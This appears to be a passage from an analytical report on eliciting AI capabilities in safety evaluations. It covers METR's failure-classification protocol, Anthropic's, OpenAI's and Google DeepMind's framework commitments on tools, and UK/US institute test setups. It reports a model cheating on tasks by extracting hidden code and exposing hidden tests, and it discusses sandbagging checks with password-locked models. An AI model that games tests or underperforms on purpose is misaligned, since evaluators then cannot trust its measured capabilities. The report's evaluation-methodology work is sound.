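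- level 3, 1 to 4 hours: it completes one and refuses to build a fake login page for a phishing test
- level 4, 4 to 16 hours: it refuses one and fails the other because it misunderstands a technical concept.

The two refusals are spurious, since a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. The misunderstanding is a real failure and stays in the score. The browser failures are harder to classify. If the browser garbles most pages, it is broken and the failures are spurious. If it only has trouble with a few sites that each need special handling, METR calls the failures a tradeoff, even though they look like a bug, because a patch for one site doesn't fix the next. We assume the second case here.

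To turn the results into a single number, the protocol averages the success rates at each level and adds up the averages to get L. It then converts L into a time horizon, H, measured in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

With no corrections, the averages are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so L is 2.5. H is about half an hour, counting the two empty levels as zero. The other rows of the table show the results when the tester corrects some of the failures.

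| How the tester treats the failures | Tasks passed | L | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 5 of 10 | 2.5 | 32 minutes |
| Removes the refusals and reruns both tasks; the agent passes one | 6 of 10 | 3.0 | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| Counts both refusals as successes; leaves the browser failures | 7 of 10 | 3.5 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| Counts the refusals and the browser failures as successes | 9 of 10 | 4.5 | 8 hours 32 minutes |

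The time horizon in the last row is 16 times as long as in the first, although the model and its original answers are the same. METR permits every row except the first. The only figure METR gave for what might be safe was a horizon below one hour. It thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing such a model, or training a version up to four times larger, would create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Only the uncorrected score is below one hour.

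The last row is the safest to use for an inability claim. A threat actor who needs to read a particular website can write special handling for it, even if that fix doesn't work on other sites. The figure may be too high, because it assumes that the agent would have completed every task it refused or couldn't read. Rerunning the tasks would show whether it is, but would take more time and computing.

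The uncorrected scores should have made the tester suspicious anyway. An agent that can do a four-hour task but fails half of the ten-minute ones probably has a fault in its setup, which is why METR treats a low success rate on easy tasks as a warning sign.

### What a third party checks and what the tester declares

For every test run that falls short of the best possible score, the tester must read the transcript and write down why the agent failed. A third party can then check the transcripts to confirm that each failed run has this summary and a legitimate reason to count as a failure. A failure qualifies if it is a real or tradeoff failure, if it never appeared on the development set, or if it remained after the tester had addressed the five biggest causes of failure there.

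In the example, the reviewer would probably accept the misunderstood concept. The browser failures would need more attention, and if the same fault had appeared on the development set, the reviewer would want to see that the tester had tried to fix it. However, METR's loosely worded checklist lets reviewers accept any failure that is a tradeoff, so a lenient reviewer could pass the browser failures based only on their label.

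The tester also reports anything suspicious in the scores. An agent that gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on successive runs of one task may be crashing or guessing. If the total score falls after the tester excludes or reruns some tasks, METR regards that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation, since these corrections are meant to remove causes of failure.

METR recommended trying the whole procedure on a well-understood model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score looks reasonable. It also suggested, but did not require, a check for sandbagging using a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the elicitation is good enough, the tester should get the model's full score without the password.

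Finally, the tester declares that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to do significantly better on the test set. They do not have to show that no such improvement exists. METR accepted that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. The tester also declares that any safety margin added to the score is large enough to cover later improvements. METR proposed checking these declarations afterwards by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the predicted performance with what agents later achieve.

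This makes the declaration weaker than an inability claim. A tester who hasn't looked very hard can honestly say they know of no easy improvement, and the rules on development work are meant to keep testers from using that excuse.

### The limits METR stated

METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using them, and no experiment had confirmed that failures fall naturally into the three categories or respond to fixes as METR expected.

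The procedure can also produce the wrong score. The score will be too high if the tester wrongly labels real failures as spurious, and too low if there is an easy improvement that the transcripts don't hint at, such as a technique that makes the model reason better about everything. A tester can spot a broken browser by reading transcripts, but can't tell from them what the model would have achieved with better reasoning.

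METR thought that if a developer's team spent a month on elicitation without large gains, this was "moderately good evidence" that others would need a large effort to find any. The team might still have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents could make such gains easy to achieve a year later.

### How METR's practice has changed

METR has since changed how it calculates a time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the version described earlier, which uses a 50% chance of success. The scoring is more systematic than adding up levels, but the result still depends on the scaffold, the budget and how testers treat failed runs.

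METR still used parts of its 2024 procedure when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It told the agents how many tokens they had left, a remedy it had suggested in 2024 for agents that submit their work unchecked. It also read transcripts by hand to look for technical faults, but only for tasks on which the commercial products did much worse than its own scaffolds, whereas the 2024 guidelines called for reading every imperfect run. Preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the simple ReAct scaffold, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, in which copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate them. A tester following the best-version rule would therefore choose a different scaffold for each model.

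False successes have become a much bigger problem. In 2024, METR worried that a developer could lower a model's score by dismissing its successes as flukes, so it recommended changing and rerunning a task only if there was a clear bug or the task had become much easier for people. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tried with its ReAct scaffold. The model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests in another. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating runs, and METR thought the scaffold's prompts could affect how often a model cheats.

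For that test, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one without the usual safeguards, along with its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. These should help with refusals and scaffold faults. OpenAI did not list fine-tuning, which came first in METR's 2024 procedure, among the things it provided.

METR has also been running out of difficult tasks. In 2024, it thought its tasks were fairly unlikely to become too easy too soon, since some would take an experienced person a week. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could complete almost all of it. The report also covered better automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

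In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. Better tools would not have led to a firmer conclusion, because the model was already doing too well on the tasks.

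METR now relies more on what developers tell it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June adds that METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, its main evidence was past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's own tests, run over ten working days, were a small supplement.

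This approach can draw on a developer's far greater knowledge of its own model, but outsiders find it harder to check than a set of transcripts. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also reviews developers' own risk reports, which raises separate questions about independence.

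Models are still being tested. METR (2026) found a substantial improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2, based on a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes capabilities as "harder to measure".

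The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful. A tester can't rerun a task like this and let a program check the answer, so deciding whether a failure is spurious or real also takes expert judgement.

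## What do developers' safety frameworks say about tools?

METR could only recommend its procedure to developers. Their commitments are in their own frontier safety frameworks, where the wording on tools ranges from a stated minimum to nothing. The wording also changes. Anthropic had a detailed clause on elicitation in 2025 but dropped it from its main policy in a 2026 rewrite. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework too.

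### Which companies promise elicitation?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that commit to safeguards on the models they deploy. Seven of them also address capability elicitation: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The other five are xAI, NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the South Korean internet company Naver and the coding start-up Magic.

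Some of those five still promise to stop if they find a danger. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Naver set conditions for halting a deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA set conditions for halting development. Unless a company also promises to test thoroughly, this leaves the same gap as the Seoul commitments, because a test in a chat window would satisfy the promise.

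A place on METR's list shows only that a policy covers elicitation in some way. Promising to try a few prompts and promising to build the best possible agent might both count. The list still includes Anthropic, so it probably reflects policies from before Anthropic's rewrite. Other companies may have changed theirs since.

### What Anthropic required in 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, called the company's default safeguards the ASL-2 Standard, after "AI Safety Level". To keep a model under that standard after a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", such as better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group, without much custom infrastructure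 or any confidential information.

Anthropic had to do four things to make its case:

- map the most likely and consequential threats, and argue that it had not left out any that carried substantial risk
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores were not the fault of the test design
- demonstrate that its researchers could not elicit sufficiently useful results from the model
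- forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full assessment.

Under the elicitation clause, the researchers needed "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". This comes close to the condition that A_test be at least as enabling as anything in A_threat, but Anthropic did not have to match an attacker's resources. Its team could work on a model for two weeks, for example, and then argue that a criminal group with six months wouldn't get much further. Some extrapolation is unavoidable because no developer can rehearse every attack, but it means the final step is an argument about what more effort would achieve, which the test doesn't measure.

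Anthropic also assumed that attackers might steal the model's weights or find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. It therefore promised to test versions without the safety training that could hide a capability. This avoided a weakness described earlier, in which an inability claim relies on the unstated assumption that the weights will stay secure.

The commitments on tools were less firm. Anthropic said it would "consider" the gains an attacker might get from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It committed "at minimum" only to basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. Fine-tuning for tool use teaches a model how to call tools, but doesn't determine which tools it has during the test. A tester could meet this minimum and provide only a command line, even though attackers can download a toolkit like Incalmo. Only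 the phrase about realistic attackers would rule out such a test. METR's 2024 minimum, by contrast, included a command line and a way to manage long tasks, and its protocol had a rule for the inference budget.

The threat actor varied with the threshold. One biological and chemical threshold concerned people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, and a higher one concerned moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams. Such programmes could build custom infrastructure and use confidential information, neither of which counted as "widely accessible". The overall standard therefore seems to have assumed a weaker threat actor than the higher threshold did.

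None of this, including the elicitation clause, applied to hacking, even though most of the careful research on how much tools add to a model's abilities is about hacking. Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, only an "ongoing assessment" that included specialised tests before or after deployment.

### When Anthropic retested, and who decided

Anthropic did not run the full assessment on every model. It first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure much like the compute-equivalent gain. Effective compute compares models after their initial training, so it would miss most improvements in tools and scaffolds. The other trigger was therefore six months' worth of new elicitation methods, measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no way to measure their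 effect. If a much better scaffold came out a month after an assessment, neither trigger would require a new assessment, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order one.

That officer and the chief executive also decided whether the evidence was good enough. They received a report on the model's capabilities, usually sought comments from inside and outside the company on important decisions, and shared their conclusion with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic.

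If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. It would then apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and check whether the model needed even stronger ones. This rule is valuable for claims that a model lacks a capability because an inconclusive test leads to more protection, and the burden falls on the developer. The rule's weakness was that the executives who would bear that burden also judged whether the test was conclusive.

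### The numbers Anthropic removed in 2024

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was more exact. It called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer between tested models and a threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both with general requirements to match the likely efforts of adversaries and make informal forecasts. It explained that specific methods could become outdated and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set an exact buffer size.

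Both points are fair. A fixed percentage may be wasteful for one model and inadequate for another. Its advantage is that an auditor with access to the accounts could check it in an afternoon, while nobody can check that way whether a team matched the efforts of a future attacker.

The older rules helped Anthropic find its own mistakes. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (generating several answers and keeping the best). These techniques are among the easiest to apply. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began tracking such gaps systematically. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed better elicitation. This was one reason it extended the interval between assessments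 from three months to six.

### What replaced the clause in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has no separate elicitation criterion in its main sections or its two appendices, and sets no minimum for tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning. Instead, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the evidence about its models' capabilities, including evaluations, as well as the safeguards and the overall level of risk. Anthropic promised "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, but did not define that phrase.

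The new policy also recommends what any frontier developer should be able to argue at each capability threshold. For weapons of a known type, the developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can base that argument on safeguards such as blocking dangerous requests and preventing theft, so it doesn't have to show that the model lacks the ability. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

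Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for known types of chemical and biological weapon. A model that fails a capability test no longer gets lighter safeguards as a result, so under-elicitation matters less for these weapons than it did in 2025.

Other parts of the policy still depend on what a model can't do. Another threshold concerns help with novel weapons for a well-resourced team, which Anthropic describes as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Testing whether a model has reached that threshold requires giving it the tools such a team would have. Anthropic also wrote that the case for believing AI systems won't sabotage the organisations using them may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy which tools the model should have in either kind of test.

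Anthropic now defines its threshold for AI research partly by results. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. A company can look for such a doubling in its own work, where the models already have the tools its staff have given them. This avoids some of the difficulty of building a realistic test, but the evidence may arrive only after the change has begun.

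The missing clause could be in another document. Anthropic said it would address legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. In December 2025, it announced one of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53, a California law. According to Anthropic, the law requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic may also do more elicitation in practice than either document requires. The change to the main policy removes a public commitment, but it doesn't show that the tests got worse.

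### Why did Anthropic change its approach?

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by saying that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the uncertainty, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

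Anthropic was having similar trouble with AI research. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage so that it did not have to rely on those assessments alone.

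Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to testing. It thought governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher capability levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also worried that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

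These are good reasons for relying less on inability claims, but weaker ones for removing the elicitation clause. Anthropic still has to find out whether its models have reached the remaining thresholds, and a minimum standard for elicitation wouldn't have made that any harder. Anthropic noted that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first policy, whereas they now browse the web and run code. A promise of basic fine-tuning for tool use adds little for these models, so the old minimum may be obsolete. That is an argument for updating it, perhaps to cover specialist toolkits and inference budgets, rather than removing it.

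### OpenAI's promise to use the best scaffolds

OpenAI set a more ambitious target in April 2025. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. The model would run at its most capable settings, almost never refuse on safety grounds, and have "the best presently-available scaffolds".

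The word "best" sets a demanding standard, which OpenAI would miss if a tester used a mediocre scaffold while a better one was publicly available. Finding the best scaffold is difficult because it can differ from one model to the next. OpenAI did not promise to compare a particular number of scaffolds or to use a given inference budget.

The clause also mentions scaffolds but no tools. OpenAI evidently had tools in mind, because its example of a biology test includes whether a system can work directly with relevant tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. But the framework does not list the tools a tester should provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new framework because it "does not discuss details of the capability evals".

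OpenAI wrote that it would adjust its elicitation to the expected level of access, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it planned to release. In its first framework, it had planned to test models fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse, so the newer wording seems narrower. If OpenAI keeps the weights private and skips fine-tuning, the result covers what ordinary users could do with the model, but not what someone who stole the weights could do. Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly accounted for the possibility of theft.

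The framework is stronger on changes after release. A model needs a new assessment if OpenAI allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant new features that make the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. This should require a new assessment for a model that was safe in a chat window and later gets control of a web browser. OpenAI also promised to watch for better elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed", but set no fixed interval.

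### Can a lower bound show inability?

OpenAI recognised that others would probably get better performance from a model later, so it regards a one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's capabilities. This is the right way to read a score from an imperfect test. However, OpenAI also uses the same score to decide that a model is below a threshold, which a lower bound cannot establish.

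OpenAI starts with automated tests that it calls "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.

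Suppose, for example, that a model with a dangerous level of hacking ability would solve 60% of the tasks in a test if someone elicited its best performance. Suppose also that OpenAI's model scores 50% with the best scaffold now available, and that a scaffold released next year would add 15 points. If the indicative threshold is 60%, OpenAI would clear a model that will later reach 65%. A threshold of 45% would work, because the model's current score already exceeds it.

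A lower bound can therefore support a finding of inability if the indicative threshold is low enough to allow for future gains. OpenAI said it takes the uncertainty into account but did not give the size of any margin. A margin also cannot cover every kind of gain. The Incalmo toolkit raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on simulated networks by 85 points. If OpenAI set the indicative threshold low enough to allow for a gain that large, almost any model would exceed it, so testers have to find and try such toolkits.

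OpenAI was more cautious about sandbagging. If a model might be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI suggested finding an elicitation method that overcomes this or using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could do. Claims that a model lacks a capability also need an upper bound when sandbagging isn't suspected.

### Thresholds that mention tools

OpenAI has two levels of capability threshold. "High" capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" ones could create a new kind of threat. Two of the Critical definitions mention tools.

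In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, when "tool-augmented", it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In biology, a model is Critical if it can be connected to tools and equipment and then complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat on its own. Each definition also has an alternative that doesn't mention tools. In cybersecurity, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. In biology, it also qualifies if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

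When OpenAI defines a threshold by what a model can do with tools, a test without tools can't show that the model is below it. The biology definition is especially hard to test because "tools and equipment" could include an automated laboratory, and OpenAI doesn't specify which equipment a tester should assume.

The High threshold for biology uses "tools" in a different sense. A model meets it if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond "tools available in 2021", meaning the resources a person would have had without the model, such as search engines. These tools are the baseline for measuring uplift and do not determine what the model can use during a test.

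### Restricted access as a safeguard

OpenAI also lists limits on tools as a way to make a dangerous model safe. Its example safeguards against a model that might act against its developer's wishes include restrictions on internet access, other tools, credentials, files and the model's ability to save its state. The corresponding argument is that the model can't cause the harm because it has no means of acting, which is a lack-of-opportunity claim. OpenAI lists this separately from the claim that the model is not capable of working autonomously, which is an inability claim and depends on capability tests.

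Assessing a model's abilities separately from its restrictions prevents a developer from counting the same restriction twice. Suppose a team tests a model without internet access, sees it fail to break into a remote server, and reports that it lacks the ability. The team then presents the released model's lack of internet access as a second layer of protection. There is only one layer, because the missing connection also caused the model to fail the test. Under OpenAI's framework, the team should first test the model's abilities with the best scaffold, then assess the restrictions.

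OpenAI suggested attacking such restrictions to see whether they hold, and running "canary evaluations", which give the model a simpler, weaker version of the security controls. If the model can't get past the weak version, it is less likely to get past the real one. Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 shows that a stated restriction may not stop a capable model.

### A second framework for regulators

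In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The new framework covers a wider range of harm, including incidents that could kill more than 50 people, whereas the Preparedness Framework deals with the death or grave injury of thousands. The new framework also repeats the "tool-augmented" wording in its highest cyber tier and the wording about tools and equipment in its highest tier for biological and other weapons.

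OpenAI's new document for regulators is less specific about the tests themselves. OpenAI again treats one-time elicitation as a lower bound and now refers to "appropriate safety margins", but gives no numbers. The document leaves out the promises to use the best available scaffolds and a model that rarely refuses. Those promises remain in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says it will keep using alongside the new document.

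OpenAI says that some of its automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that a model that passes them hasn't necessarily reached the threshold. The earlier point that successes are easier to interpret than failures doesn't apply here, because these tests measure proxies, which are often easier than the harmful task. A model that can answer basic questions about laboratory work may still be unable to guide someone through a whole project, but a model that can't answer them probably can't do so either. That inference is sound only if the model failed because it lacked the knowledge. If it failed because it couldn't open a data file, the test rules out very little.

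OpenAI also wrote that "out of an abundance of caution" it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It gave this as an example of what it had done, so it remains free to act differently next time. Anthropic's 2025 policy made this approach a rule.

### Astra and the promised rewrite

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It restated the Critical threshold without the words "tool-augmented", probably for brevity, since a model that can't run any code could hardly develop and test an exploit by itself. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the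 right tools and access".

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. When OpenAI first raised the possibility that Astra was Critical, it paused the internal work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and reports that the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

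To the framework's credit, doubt about a capability therefore had serious consequences. But OpenAI was still deciding what a Critical model required when it already had one. Whether it followed the instruction to halt depends on whether the controls it was introducing counted as the missing standard, and OpenAI itself decided that. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

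In the same 18 August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The September Astra announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* covered alignment, sandboxing, monitoring and measures that block misuse. The 2025 promise to use the best available scaffolds still seems to be in force.

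### Google DeepMind and the question of who would try harder

Google DeepMind used softer wording in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, writing that it would "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding". A tester who made a reasonable attempt would satisfy this, and the developer decides what is appropriate. Under OpenAI's "best presently-available" wording, an outsider can at least point to something better.

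The softer wording matters because Google DeepMind considers the risk acceptable if a model has reached none of its tracked or critical capability levels. If a poor scaffold hides that a model has reached one, the framework's rule leads to the wrong decision.

It treats AI research differently because it doesn't expect anyone outside the company to try harder than its own staff to get the model to do such work. This is plausible, because Google has a strong commercial interest in automating its research, along with the necessary computing power, private code and expert staff. Few outsiders could do better, so its everyday experience with the model may be more informative than a special test. The argument is less convincing for a rival laboratory or a state that stole the weights, and it doesn't rule out better scaffolds appearing later. It also doesn't apply to weapons or hacking, where an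 attacker has a stronger reason than the company to get the most out of the model.

The table compares the wording of these frameworks. It includes Anthropic's 2025 policy, which is no longer in force, to show what changed.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) |
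|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are tools named? | Scaffolding, and fine-tuning for tool use | Not for capability tests | Scaffolds for testing; tools in two Critical thresholds | Tools in two of the highest risk tiers | Scaffolding |
| Is there a minimum? | Basic fine-tuning for instructions, tool use and fewer refusals | No | Best available scaffolds, top settings and very few refusals, but no list of tools | No | Only "appropriate" scaffolding |
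| Which threat actor? | "Realistic attackers", from people with basic training to state programmes | From individuals to leading states, depending on the threshold | The adversary in each threat model, such as a novice or an expert | Novices, small organisations or experts, depending on the tier | Outsiders, except in AI research |
| Who judges whether the evidence is sufficient? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with board and trust approval in some cases | Safety Advisory Group advises; chief executive or a delegate decides; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | As in the Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind |
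| What if inability cannot be shown? | Anthropic acts as though the model has crossed the threshold | No automatic step; Anthropic explains the risk in its report | The advisory group can find the threshold crossed or ask for more research | OpenAI has treated such models as over the threshold, but does not promise to | The company cannot accept the risk just because no level was reached |

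## What tools do the UK and US institutes give the models they test?

The UK and US institutes choose tools to suit the subject of each test, so a hacking test may include software for taking programs apart, and a biology test may include packages for handling DNA sequences. Limits on how much an agent can do have changed more than the tools. In late 2024, the US institute stopped an agent in its hacking tests after 100 messages. By mid-2026, the UK institute was allowing some agents 100 million tokens or more.

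### The UK institute's approach in 2024

In April 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, free software for testing language models. Testers use it to write prompts, connect a model to tools, run the model inside a scaffold and grade its answers. Inspect includes a ready-made ReAct agent. The US institute also adopted Inspect and modified two public benchmarks to run on it.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published that October, lists the methods its testers used to get more out of a model. They rewrote prompts, adjusted settings such as the randomness of the output, fine-tuned the model, bypassed its safeguards, and built scaffolds that gave it internet access or file management. They planned to do more specialised work when the threat actor was motivated and well resourced, but the institute wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close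 to the most such an actor could achieve.

How much elicitation a model received also depended on time. The institute was piloting three tiers of testing and moved to a higher tier when less intensive tests produced concerning or surprising results.

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas, with low confidence that they capture the model's best performance | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
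| Standard | Manual elicitation designed for the model, new attacks on its safeguards and some expert probing | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

This arrangement saves effort, but it makes it riskier to conclude that a model can't do something. If a model does badly in the light tier because it lacks a tool, the result looks reassuring and nobody does the extra elicitation that would have exposed the mistake. The institute listed the possibility of such false negatives among its open scientific questions.

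It also thought testers should ideally retest a model after its developer connects it to a new tool, or after someone else releases a better agent framework. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model could have gone up to six months without being retested with a new framework.

To save time, the institute wrote its methods and a draft report before it received a model. The plan included guidelines for elicitation but left the final prompts and tool set-up open so testers could adapt them to the model.

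### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 shortly before their release. Both models are long out of date, but the reports describe the testers' tools in unusual detail.

To test Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) built a simple ReAct agent that worked in an isolated Linux environment. They used much the same design for o1, with some fixes described below (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

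| Test | Tools supplied | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| US biology questions | Python with bioinformatics packages for two of the five question sets; no such tools for the other three | Usually one answer per question |
| US hacking tasks (Cybench) | Command line, Python, file tools, standard security software, and Ghidra, which turns a finished program back into readable code | 100 messages per attempt, ten attempts |
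| UK hacking tasks | The same kinds of tool | Ten attempts |
| US machine-learning tasks (MLAgentBench) | Command line, Python, file editing and internet access | For Sonnet, 60 messages and five attempts; for o1, 100 messages or two hours of tool use, and ten attempts |
| UK software and reasoning tasks | Command line, Python and file editing, plus a web browser for some research questions | Usually ten attempts |

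The institutes compared each model with other recent ones. In the next table, a hacking task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in ten attempts. MLAgentBench scores range from 0% for the starting program to 100% for the best human result. The other scores are averages over single attempts.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
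| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The o1 report gives that model's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. An apprentice here has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience.

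Sonnet was the comparison model in several of the o1 tests, and some of its scores had changed by about ten points within a month. Its score fell from 57% to 49% on MLAgentBench and rose from 36% to 46% on the apprentice-level tasks. The institutes had changed some limits and dropped some tasks between the two exercises, so small differences between the two reports are poor evidence about the models.

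The US institute's Cybench scores were also well above those that Zhang and colleagues, who created the benchmark, had published for similar models. Zhang and colleagues reported 17.5% for both GPT-4o and the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, taking the best of three attempts. The US institute allowed ten attempts, provided a larger set of tools and repaired some of the tasks. It recorded 27.5% for GPT-4o and 32.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and nobody separated the effect of the tools from that of the extra attempts.

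### Biology questions with and without tools

The biology tests help fill the gap in evidence on how much tools add outside hacking and programming. The US institute compared the models with PhD-level experts on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The experts could use outside software for the questions on DNA and protein sequences and on cloning (assembling pieces of DNA). The institute therefore gave the models a Python interpreter for these two sets, with free packages for reading sequences and simulating cloning. Staff read the logs of trial runs and fixed common errors before the main test.

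They then ran the same questions without Python. US AISI and UK AISI published the comparison as charts and summarised it in words:

- On the 600 sequence questions, Python significantly improved the scores of Sonnet and o1-preview. With it, Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts.
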